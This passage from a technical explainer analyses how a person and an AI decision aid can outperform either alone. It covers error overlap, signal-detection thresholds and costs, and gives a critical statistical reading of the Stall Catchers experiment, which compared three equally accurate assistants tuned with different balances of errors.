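The one exception is when a calibrated member gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. That member is always right about those items, whatever the other member thinks. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one member normally decide and having the other override only obvious errors. In practice, this can fail because people are sometimes wrong when they feel sure.

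Combining a person and an AI can still succeed under the theorem, but success isn't guaranteed. The theorem also covers only rules that use the stated probabilities, whereas an annotator who sees an unexpected flag can watch the video again and notice something new. For designers who want more assurance, Peng and colleagues identify two things that make combination work in other settings. The first is independent errors, which nobody can count on with a human and an AI. The second is data on joint behaviour, meaning both members' answers to the same items, together with the truth. With such data for batch A, the organisers would see that the two members disagree on every stalled vessel and agree on every flowing one, so they could label all 150 correctly.

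### Kinds of item where each is better

Joint data can show where each member has the advantage. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide items into kinds and give the human and the AI an average loss, or error, on each kind. They assume that the final answer's loss on any kind lies between the two members' losses. If h is the human's loss on a kind of item, a the AI's, and w the weight that the final decision gives to the human, then

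Team loss − AI loss = the average of w × (h − a) over all items

When the AI is better overall, the team beats it only if this average is negative, so the final decision must give the human most weight on the kinds of item where she has the lower loss. Complementarity is impossible in two cases. If one member is at least as good as the other on every kind of item, the team can do no better than follow that member. If w is the same for all items, the team's loss is a weighted average of the two members' average losses, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two.

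In an invented example, doctors rate the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. On average, the doctors are off by 0.75 grades and the AI by 0.50. Half the patients are type 1 and half are type 2. The final rating gives the doctor's rating a weight of 25% for type 1 patients and 75% for type 2 patients.

| | Doctor | AI | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller differences:** type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
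| **Smaller differences:** type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| **Average** | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| **Larger differences:** type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| **Larger differences:** type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| **Average** | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The weights and average losses are the same in both versions, but the team beats the AI only in the version with larger differences, because relying more on the better member reduces the loss more there. This supports the idea behind complementary tuning that two members with opposite strengths can achieve more together than two equally accurate members with similar strengths.

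A team can gain even when both members find the same images hard, for example because the images are blurred, if one member copes with them much better. In another version, both members do worse on type 1, where the doctor is off by 1.48 grades and the AI by 0.53. On type 2, the doctor is off by 0.02 and the AI by 0.47. The team's average loss is again 0.45.

However, Donahue and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a team that achieves complementarity can't improve on the unaided human for every kind of item. In the version with larger differences, the team's loss on type 2 is 0.46, compared with 0.35 for the doctor alone. If the kinds of item correspond to groups of people, one group may get worse decisions while the average improves.

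The model is harder to apply to missed stalls than to types of patient. A doctor can see which type a patient belongs to, but an annotator can't first sort vessels into "stalled" and "flowing", because that is what she has to decide. She can see the direction of a disagreement, such as when the assistant flags a vessel that looks clear to her. How much weight to give that flag depends on the assistant's operating point, which the next section covers.

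### How much overlap a team can afford

Error overlap affects both how much a team could gain and how well it must choose. Suppose the final answer always matches a shared one. To beat both members, the team must then resolve a larger share of its disagreements correctly than its more accurate member would alone. Three invented teams show how that share changes:

| | Person 75%, AI 80%, independent errors | Person 75%, AI 80%, overlapping errors | Person 60%, AI 90%, independent errors |
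|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60% | 65% | 54% |
| Only the AI right | 20% | 15% | 36% |
| Only the person right | 15% | 10% | 6% |
| Both wrong | 5% | 10% | 4% |
| **Disagreements the team must resolve correctly** | **over 57%** | **over 60%** | **over 86%** |
| **Highest possible accuracy** | **95%** | **90%** | **96%** |

When a person and an AI make many of the same errors, the best accuracy they could reach together is lower, and it is slightly harder for the team to beat both of them. It is much harder when the AI is far more accurate than the person, because when only one of them is right, it is seldom the person.

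A team with a high ceiling can still perform poorly if it chooses badly between its members' answers. In the knee MRI data, the radiologist and the AI were both initially wrong in 5.4% of cases, close to the 4.7% expected if their errors were independent. Perfect choices would have given the team about 95% accuracy, but it reached only 77%. In the colorectal data, the endoscopist and the AI were both wrong in 13.0% of cases, about twice the 6.3% expected from independence. The ceiling was therefore lower, at 87%, but the endoscopists came much closer to it. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proposes using the better answer on each item as the benchmark for complementarity. A team that only chooses between its members' answers cannot beat this benchmark, because even perfect choices would only equal it.

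*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of overlap in teams whose answers are combined by a statistical model. In the study, 145 people and five image-recognition networks sorted 4,800 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven". The correlation between underlying confidence scores was about 0.4 for a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. A network therefore often added information where a second person would have repeated the same error.

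Steyvers and colleagues compared a mixed pair, one person and one network, with a pair of humans and a pair of networks rather than with its own two members. This comparison is useful for an organiser who can afford a second opinion and must decide where to get it. The mixed pair beat both other pairs only when the person and the network were similarly accurate. The paper's model predicts that it would win for more combinations of human and network accuracy if their scores were uncorrelated, but a large enough difference in accuracy would still prevent a gain. The networks date from 2022 or earlier, so the correlations may differ for newer models. Shi and colleagues found overlap between human raters and Anthropic's Sonnet, which is a reason to measure the correlation again.

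The same experiment shows that using each member's confidence and typical errors helps a combination resolve disagreements. On the most distorted pictures, combining only the labels gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding both members' confidence raised this to 72.2%. The model also learned each member's typical errors in each category from pictures with known answers, and correcting for these raised accuracy to 74.8%. That last step uses the kind of data that Peng and colleagues call for.

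Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to state exactly how much overlap is too much. They argue that above a critical correlation between the members' errors, no rule based on answers and confidence can achieve complementarity. Below it, they give the best possible accuracy as

Team accuracy = a + e × Φ[(d − κ) / √2]

Here a and e are the better member's accuracy and error rate, and d is the lower of the two members' discriminations. The correction κ is zero when the members' errors are uncorrelated and grows with the correlation. Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a proportion, so it is the inverse of the z used earlier.

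The formula can't hold as stated. When d and κ are both zero, the members cannot tell positives from negatives and their errors are uncorrelated. Φ(0) is one half, so the formula still gives a gain of half the error rate. Two people tossing coins, each right 50% of the time, would together be right 75% of the time. This contradicts Guo and colleagues' own proof that without informative confidence, a team can do no better than its better member.

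Across 4,000 human-AI pairs from the picture experiment, those below the proposed critical correlation gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while those above it gained 0.3, which was not distinguishable from zero. Lower correlation was associated with larger gains, but a designer can't rely on the formula to predict their size.

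## Choosing which errors the assistant should make

Once the designer knows which errors the annotators make, the next step is to calculate what different assistants could do about them. The example here is the average volunteer in the Stall Catchers study, who found 57% of the stalls and correctly cleared 75% of the flowing vessels when she worked alone. Half the vessels are stalled, so she is right 66% of the time. She can have one of three assistants, each 75% accurate:

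- The **balanced** assistant has a TPR of 75% and a TNR of 75%.
- The **high-TPR** assistant has a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 55%.
- The **high-TNR** assistant has a TPR of 55% and a TNR of 95%.

Inkpen and colleagues simulated these three assistants to fix the rates exactly, then tested them with volunteers. A designer could use the arithmetic to estimate the results before running such a test.

### What each assistant has to offer

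If the volunteer's errors are independent of the assistant's within each type of vessel, stalled or flowing, the chance that both are wrong is the product of their error rates. With the high-TPR assistant, that chance is 43% × 5%, or 2.2%, for a stalled vessel and 25% × 45%, or 11.3%, for a flowing one. The average is 6.7%, so at least one of them is right on 93.3% of the vessels. The same calculation gives 91.5% and 89.7% for the other two assistants.

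| 200 vessels, half of them stalled | Balanced | High-TPR | High-TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the assistant says "stalled" | 32 stalled, 19 flowing | 41 stalled, 34 flowing | 24 stalled, 4 flowing |
| Only the volunteer says "stalled" | 14 stalled, 19 flowing | 3 stalled, 14 flowing | 26 stalled, 24 flowing |
| **At least one is right, independent errors** | **91.5%** | **93.3%** | **89.7%** |
| **At least one is right, greatest possible overlap** | **75%** | **85%** | **76%** |
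| **Best fixed rule for the two labels, independent errors** | **75%** | **75%** | **76%** |

The high-TPR assistant leads the balanced one by only about two points, but the lead grows if the assistant's errors overlap with the volunteer's. In the worst case, the weaker of the two on each kind of vessel is right only where the other is also right. The volunteer then adds nothing to the balanced assistant, which is at least as good as she is on both kinds. The high-TPR assistant still finds 95% of the stalls and the volunteer clears 75% of the flowing vessels, so at least one of them is right on 85% of vessels overall. Since real errors usually overlap to some extent, this is a better argument for complementary tuning than the figures for independent errors.

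These percentages are ceilings, which the team would reach only if it settled every disagreement correctly. A fixed rule based only on the two labels does far worse. The best such rule records whichever answer is more often right for each combination of labels. With the balanced and high-TPR assistants, that means always copying the assistant, which gives 75%. With the high-TNR assistant, it means recording a stall if either member reports one, which finds 81% of the stalls and correctly labels 71% of the flowing vessels, for an overall 76%. The high-TNR assistant is therefore slightly better than the others if software will combine the labels, even though it has the lowest ceiling for independent errors.

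Even that one-point advantage depends on the volunteer and the assistant finding different stalls. If she also finds every stall that the high-TNR assistant finds, the pair finds 57% of the stalls under the "either" rule instead of 81%. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, prove a general version of this for a radiologist and an AI with a fixed threshold. Under an "either" rule, the pair does better when their scores are less correlated on diseased patients and more correlated on healthy ones. Under a "both" rule, the reverse holds. A single figure for error overlap is therefore not enough to choose a rule.

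Almost all of the high-TPR assistant's extra potential is in the 75 or so vessels that it flags as stalled and she would have called flowing. Of these, 41 are stalled and 34 are flowing. All 75 have the same pair of labels, so she can only separate them by looking at the video again. If she accepts every "flowing" label from the assistant, the team beats 75% accuracy as long as her rejection rate is at least 1.2 times as high for false flags as for real ones. The high-TNR assistant leaves her with a less promising group, the 50 vessels that she calls stalled and it calls flowing. Of these, 26 are stalled, so the assistant's disagreement gives her almost no information about which label is right.

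People may be even less selective than this. In the ten data sets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people adopted correct advice that contradicted them 34% of the time, and kept their own correct answer against wrong advice 80% of the time. At those rates, the volunteer would score between 71% and 72% with any of the three assistants. Settling every disagreement by tossing a coin would give 70.5%. The coin toss, one of several benchmark strategies in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), is a useful lower benchmark for a designer's forecast.

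### Changing the criterion after a flag

Fixed rules use only the labels, so they treat a vessel that looks almost stalled the same as one that is plainly flowing. Signal detection theory accounts for this difference, and engineers have used it since the 1980s to study people who work with alarms.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an operator in a cockpit or control room who checks the data when an automatic monitor raises an alarm. Designers usually set such a monitor to give the best balance of detections and false alarms on its own. They showed that this setting does not give the best performance for the operator and monitor together, and that the right setting depends on the operator's workload. More alarms do not always help. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, report that Sorkin and Woods's analysis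 showed the pair may beat the operator alone only when the monitor's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

In the same year, Robinson and Sorkin proposed a model of how the person should use a yes/no flag, now known as the contingent criterion model. The person judges the evidence herself but applies a laxer criterion after a flag and a stricter one when there is none. How far she should move it depends on how much the flag changes the odds. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology article, sets out the steps. If both kinds of error are equally costly, the ideal criterion after a flag is

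c₊ = ln[(1 − P₊) / P₊] / d'

Here P₊ is the chance that a flagged vessel is stalled, and d' is the person's own discrimination. The criterion after no flag, c₋, has the same formula with the chance that an unflagged vessel is stalled. The team's two error rates then follow:

Team TPR = TPR(A) × Φ(d'/2 − c₊) + [1 − TPR(A)] × Φ(d'/2 − c₋)

Team FPR = FPR(A) × Φ(−d'/2 − c₊) + [1 − FPR(A)] × Φ(−d'/2 − c₋)

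TPR(A) and FPR(A) are the assistant's rates, and Φ again turns standard deviations into a proportion.

The volunteer's d' is z(0.57) − z(0.25), or 0.85, and her usual criterion is 0.25, which is slightly strict. When the balanced assistant flags a vessel, the chance of a stall rises from 50% to 75%, so her criterion should drop to ln(1/3) / 0.85, or −1.29. When it doesn't, her criterion should rise to +1.29. With these criteria, she would call 96% of the flagged stalls and 19% of the unflagged ones "stalled". The team's TPR is 0.75 × 0.957 + 0.25 × 0.193, or 76.6%. Its TNR is the same because the assistant's error rates are symmetrical.

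For a quicker estimate, Meyer and Kuchar (2021), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best possible team discrimination for many pairs of human and aid and fitted a formula to the results:

d'(team) ≈ √[d'(H)² + d'(A)² − 0.3 × d'(H) × d'(A)]

The balanced assistant's d' is z(0.75) − z(0.25), or 1.35. The formula gives a team d' of √(0.72 + 1.82 − 0.34), or about 1.48, which corresponds to 77% accuracy with a threshold midway between the humps. The step-by-step calculation gives 1.45, so the formula slightly overestimates d' here. Without the last term, the formula describes an assistant that shows its score rather than a yes/no flag, and the best team accuracy rises to 79%.

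Even a person who used the balanced assistant perfectly would therefore add only about two percentage points to what it could do alone. The gain is larger when the person and the assistant are closer in sensitivity. According to Meyer and Kuchar, a person and an aid who each have a d' of 1 can reach about 1.3 together, but an aid with a d' of 2 rises only to 2.06 with the same person's help. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the person and the aid receive independent information. People usually change their criterion less than they should, and in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, participants' results were closest to those of the least efficient strategies.

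### Why the second look matters

Under the ideal criteria, team accuracy is 77.8% with either the high-TPR or the high-TNR assistant. The volunteer is clearly weaker on stalls, but this doesn't affect the result because in the model she can abandon her strict criterion whenever the odds call for it. If she moves only halfway from her usual criterion to the ideal one, team accuracy is even slightly higher with the high-TNR assistant, at 76.6% against 76.0%.

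The case for the high-TPR assistant must therefore rest on something the model leaves out. Meyer and Kuchar assume that a flag changes the person's criterion but not how well she can tell cases apart. They mention an earlier experiment whose data suggested otherwise, perhaps because people examine a case more carefully after an alert. Suppose the volunteer rewatches each flagged vessel slowly, which raises her d' on those vessels from 0.85 to 1.5, and her errors remain independent of the assistant's.

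| | Balanced | High-TPR | High-TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Team with ideal criteria | 76.6% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| Team with ideal criteria and a better look at flagged vessels | 79.5% | 83.5% | 78.0% |
| Share of vessels flagged | 50% | 70% | 30% |

The high-TPR assistant now has a clear advantage. It sends almost every stall back for a better look, while the high-TNR assistant sends back mostly vessels that were easy to decide anyway, since 92% of its flags are right. However, the high-TPR assistant makes her watch 70% of the vessels again. The figure of 1.5 is invented, and a designer should measure the real one by giving annotators a second look at a sample of flagged items and checking whether they separate real flags from false ones better than before. If they don't, extra flags will change which errors they make without making them much more accurate.

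### The accuracy cost of moving a threshold

The three simulated assistants are equally accurate, which makes the comparison clean, but they differ in how well they can separate the two classes. The balanced assistant has a d' of 1.35. The other two each have a d' of z(0.95) − z(0.45), or 1.77, and could be right about 81% of the time at a balanced threshold. A designer therefore can't turn a 75/75 detector into a 95/55 detector by moving the threshold.

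The calculation of what she would get instead takes three steps, assuming two bell curves of equal width:

1. A TPR of 95% corresponds to a z of 1.645.
2. Subtracting the detector's d' of 1.349 leaves 0.296, which is the z of the false-positive rate.
3. Converting back gives a false-positive rate of about 62%, so the TNR is 38%.

The detector's accuracy on a balanced set falls from 75% to about 67%. It flags 78% of all vessels.

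Real detectors can have a similar trade-off. *Tri-Reader* (2026) describes an AI pipeline that marks possible nodules in lung scans. Its developers chose a low threshold for one stage to keep 95% of the real nodules (397 of 417). At that threshold, the stage also passes on 725 false candidates, so its precision is 35%, and it forwards 72% of everything it receives. These figures imply a TNR of about 37%, almost exactly the value the equal-variance calculation gives for the blood-vessel detector.

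The threshold that suits the team depends again on what the volunteer does with a flag:

| One detector, d' = 1.35 | Share of vessels flagged | Detector alone | Team with ideal criteria | Team with a better look at flagged vessels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 75%, TNR 75% | 50% | 75.0% | 76.6% | 79.5% |
| TPR 85%, TNR 62% | 61% | 73.6% | 75.9% | 80.7% |
| TPR 95%, TNR 38% | 78% | 66.7% | 72.8% | 80.5% |

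If flags don't make her look more carefully, every step away from the balanced threshold lowers accuracy, and at a TPR of 95% the team is less accurate than the balanced detector alone. If flags do make her look more carefully, the moderate threshold is the best of the three. It is just over one point more accurate than the balanced threshold, and moving on to the extreme threshold would add work and slightly reduce accuracy. These gains are much smaller than the four points that seemed possible with the simulated 95/55 assistant. A study that compares equally accurate simulated assistants therefore overstates what a designer can achieve by moving the threshold of an existing model, although training can sometimes change the errors in other ways.

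An assistant set for teamwork may also score worse when tested alone. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of AI help with marking brief arousals in sleep recordings, used a threshold that the researchers assumed would suit collaboration. At that threshold, the AI's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.51. At the other threshold they considered, it was 0.59, slightly above the average human annotator's. Choosing by F1 alone would have favored the second threshold, regardless of which one helped annotators more.

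### When positives are less common

All the figures so far assume that half the vessels are stalled. In the ordinary Stall Catchers game, only 20% are. With the same TPR and TNR as before, the three assistants are then no longer equally accurate:

| | Accuracy at 50% stalled | Accuracy at 20% stalled | Share of flags that are right at 20% | At least one is right at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% | 75% | 43% | 92.9% |
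| High-TPR | 75% | 63% | 35% | 90.6% |
| High-TNR | 75% | 87% | 73% | 95.1% |

The high-TPR assistant's accuracy is then 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 55%, or 63%, and the high-TNR assistant's is 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 95%, or 87%. The team's ceiling is now also higher with the high-TNR assistant. If errors are independent, the high-TPR assistant gives the higher ceiling only when more than about 37% of the vessels are stalled. An organiser who cares about overall accuracy could therefore pick the wrong assistant by using a balanced test to choose one for the ordinary game.

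High accuracy can go with a very low true positive rate (TPR) when positives are rare. *Cyst-X* (2025), a study of AI models that sort pancreatic cysts into high and low risk, gives an example. The researchers chose each threshold on validation data to keep specificity at 90% or more, close to the lower end of three radiologists' results. At one outside centre, a model reached 92% specificity and 86% accuracy but found only 12.5% of the high-risk cases. Those rates imply that about 9% of the cases were high-risk, so calling every case low-risk would have been about 91% accurate. The researchers warn that a threshold may behave differently on new patients, especially when the new group is small or has a different mix of cases.

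### Weighing misses, false alarms and checks

Accuracy counts a missed stall and a false alarm as equally bad. If one is worse, the designer needs to set a penalty for each. For a detector that labels items alone and gives calibrated probabilities, the standard rule is to say "stalled" when the probability exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the penalty for a false alarm and M the penalty for a miss. If F is 3 and M is 10, the threshold is 3/13, or about 23%. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, by Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, gives an equivalent rule in terms of prevalence and payoffs.

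An assistant's flag has a different effect, because a person stands between it and the final label. The flag matters mainly on vessels that she would otherwise clear. It costs her the time to check, K, and it does good only if she accepts it when it is right. Let a be the share of correct flags that she accepts, f the share of false flags that she accepts, and p the chance that a vessel with this score is stalled, given that she would have called it flowing. A flag is worth showing when

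p × a × M > (1 − p) × f × F + K

which is the same as

p > (f × F + K) / (a × M + f × F)

Suppose each check counts as a loss of 1 unit, and the annotator accepts 80% of correct flags and 30% of false ones. The assistant should flag a vessel when p is above 1.9 / 8.9, or 21%. If she accepted 80% of the false flags as well, the threshold would be 33%. Designers can therefore allow more false alarms when annotators are good at rejecting them, which is the premise of complementary tuning. If the loss from checking is greater than a × M, no flag is worth showing.

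To choose among finished assistants, the designer can add up the same costs. The next table assumes 1,000 vessels and independent errors. The volunteer keeps all her own "stalled" labels and checks only the flags that contradict her. (Total costs come from unrounded counts.)

| | Misses | False alarms | Checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50% stalled:** no assistant | 215 | 125 | 0 | 2,525 |
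| Balanced | 86 | 153 | 255 | 1,574 |
| High-TPR | 52 | 176 | 373 | **1,416** |
| High-TNR | 120 | 131 | 137 | 1,733 |
| **20% stalled:** no assistant | 86 | 200 | 0 | 1,460 |
| Balanced | 34 | 245 | 215 | 1,294 |
| High-TPR | 21 | 281 | 352 | 1,401 |
| High-TNR | 48 | 209 | 77 | **1,186** |

The costs and the volunteer's responses are the same in both halves of the table, but the best assistant changes with prevalence. Few projects can say exactly how much worse a missed stall is than a check, so it may be easier to ask how much worse it would have to be to change the decision. With half the vessels stalled, the high-TPR assistant is better than the high-TNR one if a miss is worse than about 5.4 checks. At 20% prevalence, a miss has to be worse than about 18 checks.

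Annotators may not choose the best threshold if they set it themselves. In an experiment by Botzer and colleagues, 72 engineering students set the threshold of a device that flagged faulty products. They knew the fault rate and the payoffs, but their settings were still not optimal. The students who also saw how often a flag and an all-clear would be right came closest to the optimum. Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, write that users struggle with such settings because they react strongly to false alarms and have difficulty collecting the information they would need.

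The best alerting threshold can differ between annotators. In *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) had 47 people correct texts with a simulated spell-checker at different thresholds. The better threshold depended on both the person's ability and the difficulty of the text. For the more able people, the more sensitive threshold cut errors by 30% on the easier texts. Participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the threshold that had worked better for them, so asking annotators which setting they like is a poor substitute for measuring a and f. The designer should measure both again after changing the threshold, because annotators who see many false flags may begin to reject the correct ones too.

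## A test with equally accurate assistants: labelling blood vessels

The best assistant for the average Stall Catchers volunteer depends on how she reacts to its flags, so we can't identify it by arithmetic alone. Inkpen and colleagues therefore tested the balanced, high-TPR and high-TNR assistants with real volunteers. According to them, nobody had yet tested how an AI's balance of errors affects a team's accuracy. Kocielnik and colleagues had compared two equally accurate versions of a scheduling assistant that avoided different errors, but they studied how people perceived and accepted it.

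### Four stages and three simulated assistants

Stall Catchers suited the experiment because neither people nor machines do the task perfectly, so a team could do better than either. More than 900 people had entered a competition to build models for the game, and none of the 50 or so resulting models matched the experts.

The 58 volunteers were existing players in the United States, aged 18 to 82, and ranged from novices to experts. They used a version of the game without scores, a leaderboard or chat, and they did not have to mark where a stall was. Each volunteer worked through four stages in one sitting:

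| | Videos | Assistant | Correct answer shown after each video |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage 1** | 20 | No | Yes |
| **Stage 2** | 40 | No | No |
| **Stage 3** | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| **Stage 4** | 40 | Yes | No |

In Stages 3 and 4, a small robot icon pointed to "Flowing" or "Stalled" before the volunteer answered. Each volunteer had one assistant, chosen at random, and nobody told them how accurate it was or which errors it tended to make. All three assistants were right on 30 of the 40 videos in each stage. The balanced assistant made five errors on stalled vessels and five on flowing ones. The high-TPR assistant missed one stall and wrongly flagged nine flowing vessels, while the high-TNR assistant missed nine stalls and wrongly flagged one flowing vessel. Inkpen and colleagues simulated the assistants to keep their accuracy equal, because moving a real model's threshold would also change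 its accuracy.

The main comparison is between Stage 2 and Stage 4, when volunteers received no feedback. Half of them saw one set of videos in Stage 2 and the other in Stage 4, and the rest saw the sets in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty between the sets can't explain the results.

### Gains with each assistant

| | Accuracy, alone → with assistant | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
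| Balanced | 66% → 72% | 57% → 66% | 75% → 79% |
| High-TPR | 68% → 77% | 59% → 72% | 77% → 81% |
| High-TNR | 66% → 72% | 56% → 60% | 75% → 84% |

Overall, volunteers improved from 66% to 73% accuracy, far more than chance would explain. They were weaker on stalled vessels, so the high-TPR assistant was the one that complemented them. The volunteers who used it improved the most, and they were the only group whose average accuracy with help exceeded both the assistant's and their own without it. But they beat the assistant's 75% by less than one video in 40.

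The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.55). This test is weak evidence about the assistants because it averages each group's accuracy over Stages 2 and 4, and nobody had yet seen an assistant in Stage 2. The groups' gains are more relevant to a designer. The high-TPR group gained nine points and the others gained six. The published statistics imply that the difference between two groups' gains has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the difference would have to be around seven points to be distinguishable from chance. The experiment was too small to detect a three-point advantage or rule one out.

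Inkpen and colleagues also tested each group's TPR and TNR separately. Three of the six rates rose significantly: TPR with the balanced and high-TPR assistants, and TNR with the high-TNR assistant. In each case the volunteers had started below the assistant on that rate. This is what complementary tuning would predict, but two of the three results are weak, with p-values of 0.035 and 0.047, and would not survive a correction for making six tests. The rise in TPR with the high-TPR assistant (p = 0.004) would. (The paper's table of these rates gives smaller p-values for the two weak results, but those in the text match the reported test statistics.)

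A larger problem is that no group continued without an assistant. Volunteers saw the correct answers to 40 videos in Stage 3, so they may simply have become better at the task by Stage 4. Inkpen and colleagues argue against a learning effect because accuracy hardly changed between Stages 1 and 2 and fell slightly between Stages 3 and 4. But neither comparison measures what people learned during Stage 3, which introduced the assistant and the extra feedback together. Practice might explain why volunteers with the high-TPR assistant correctly labelled slightly more flowing vessels than before, although the assistant was much worse than they were at recognising them. It is less likely to explain differences between the groups, since everyone had the same amount of practice.

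### Low, middle and high performers

Inkpen and colleagues then used a clustering method to sort the volunteers into three groups by their Stage 2 accuracy.

| | People | Stage 1 (practice) | Stage 2 (alone) | Stage 4 (with assistant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers | 16 | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Middle performers | 33 | 68% | 68% | 74% |
| High performers | 9 | 83% | 88% | 88% |

Fifteen of the 16 low performers improved and none got worse, but as a group they remained clearly below the assistant's 75% accuracy, so they would have produced better labels by copying the assistant every time. The high performers stayed well above that level. Tuning made no significant difference in either group, though with only nine high performers even a large effect could have gone unnoticed.

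The middle performers are the reason people cite this study as evidence for complementary tuning:

| Middle performers | People | Alone | With assistant | Improved | Beat the assistant's 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 12 | 66% | 70% | 5 | 2 |
| High-TPR | 8 | 70% | 80% | 7 | 6 |
| High-TNR | 13 | 68% | 72% | 8 | 5 |

Only users of the high-TPR assistant improved significantly (p = 0.015). The gains with the other two were too variable to distinguish from chance. Inkpen and colleagues conclude that people whose accuracy is close to the AI's are particularly sensitive to how it is tuned.

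That conclusion rests on eight people. A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another do not show that the two gains differ. The paper does report a significant effect of the assistant among middle performers (p = 0.043), but this test again averages Stages 2 and 4, and the eight high-TPR users were already the most accurate before they saw an assistant. The paper does not directly compare the gains, but a rough calculation from its published figures shows that the eight gained about six points more than the other 25 middle performers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +14 points, so the true advantage could be large or there could be none.

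The count of people who beat the assistant is also fragile. Six of the eight high-TPR users beat it, against seven of the other 25, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. If one of the six had scored exactly 75%, that probability would be 11%. With 40 videos, someone whose true accuracy with an assistant was 75% would score above 75% about 44% of the time. The eight also needed a smaller improvement than the others to pass 75%.

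Noise also affects the finding that the assistants helped some middle performers and harmed others. Eleven of the 33 did worse with an assistant than alone, but around eight would have appeared to do worse even if all 33 had truly improved by the average six points.

Another problem with sorting people by a test score is regression to the mean. People with very low scores have usually had some bad luck, so they tend to do better next time even if nothing has changed, and people with very high scores tend to do worse. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* describes how easily this can be mistaken for the effect of a programme when there is no comparison group. Inkpen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.59 between volunteers' baseline accuracy and their gain. A correlation of about −0.4 would be expected even if everyone had truly gained the same amount,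 because good luck on the baseline test raises measured baseline accuracy and lowers the measured gain.

Stage 1 scores offer a rough check because they weren't used to sort the participants. The low performers scored 53% in Stage 1, only two points more than in Stage 2, so regression probably explains a small part of their 16-point rise. The high performers scored 83% in Stage 1. If that is closer to their true ability, their accuracy should have fallen in Stage 4 without help, so the assistant may have helped them. Regression matters least for the middle performers, who were already near the average. Regression also can't easily explain a difference between assistants, since it would affect all three.

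The comparison by skill would have been more reliable if the organisers had grouped volunteers by skill before assigning them assistants. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, a paper on trials of pain treatments, recommends grouping participants by baseline score before randomising them. Volunteers did not see an assistant until Stage 3, so the organisers could have grouped them after Stage 2 and then assigned the assistants within each group, which would have given each assistant 11 middle performers.

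### Why wrong flags did less harm

When the high-TPR assistant was wrong, volunteers gave the same wrong answer 32% of the time, compared with 44% for the balanced assistant and 52% for the high-TNR one. The difference between the high-TPR and high-TNR groups was significant (p = 0.009). When the advice was right, the three groups agreed with it about equally often.

Inkpen and colleagues suggest that a recommendation may lead people to look for evidence in its favour, and that volunteers who know well what a flowing vessel looks like may find it easier to reject a false "stalled" than a false "flowing". But the volunteers' unaided ability could explain most of the difference. Nine of the high-TPR assistant's ten errors were on flowing vessels, which these volunteers got right 77% of the time alone, while nine of the high-TNR assistant's ten errors were on stalled vessels, which that group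 got right only 56% of the time. Even people who ignored the advice would therefore have appeared to reject more of the high-TPR assistant's errors.

The volunteers' Stage 2 rates show roughly how many right answers each group would have given if it had ignored the assistant, assuming that the vessels the assistant got wrong were no harder than others of the same type.

| Right answers, as a share of all videos | Balanced | High-TPR | High-TNR |
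|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant right:** expected if ignored | 49.5% | 49.2% | 51.0% |
| **Assistant right:** observed | 58% | 60% | 60% |
| **Assistant wrong:** expected if ignored | 16.5% | 18.8% | 14.5% |
| **Assistant wrong:** observed | 14% | 17% | 12% |
| **Net gain** | 6.0 points | 9.0 points | 6.5 points |

Each group lost about two points from wrong advice, the high-TPR group slightly less than the others. Most of the high-TPR group's advantage came from right advice, which added about 11 points, compared with about nine for each of the other two groups. Much of that advice concerned stalled vessels, where the volunteers had the most to gain. Complementary tuning could therefore have helped even if people were no better at judging the advice, because it put the assistant's correct answers where the volunteers needed them and its errors where they could cope. But the differences between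 groups are small and could be partly due to chance.

The high-TPR users still leaned towards answering "flowing". They missed 28% of the stalls and wrongly flagged 19% of the flowing vessels. A user with the same baseline rates who adjusted her criterion ideally after each recommendation would have found 81% of the stalls and cleared 76% of the flowing vessels, for an accuracy of about 78.5%. The volunteers therefore came close to the best result that the contingent criterion model allows, but they accepted too few of the flags.

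The same check also weakens the paper's conclusion that highly skilled people can generally tell when to follow the AI. The nine high performers agreed with 91% of the right advice and rejected 80% of the wrong advice. But someone with their baseline accuracy who ignored the assistant would have agreed with 88% of the right advice and rejected 88% of the wrong advice, so these figures don't show that the high performers were good at judging advice.

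### What the volunteers said they did

After Stage 4, Inkpen and colleagues asked the volunteers how they had used the recommendations, and sorted the answers into categories:

- Nineteen followed the assistant when they were unsure.
- Ten used it to check their answer, or watched the video again when it disagreed with them.
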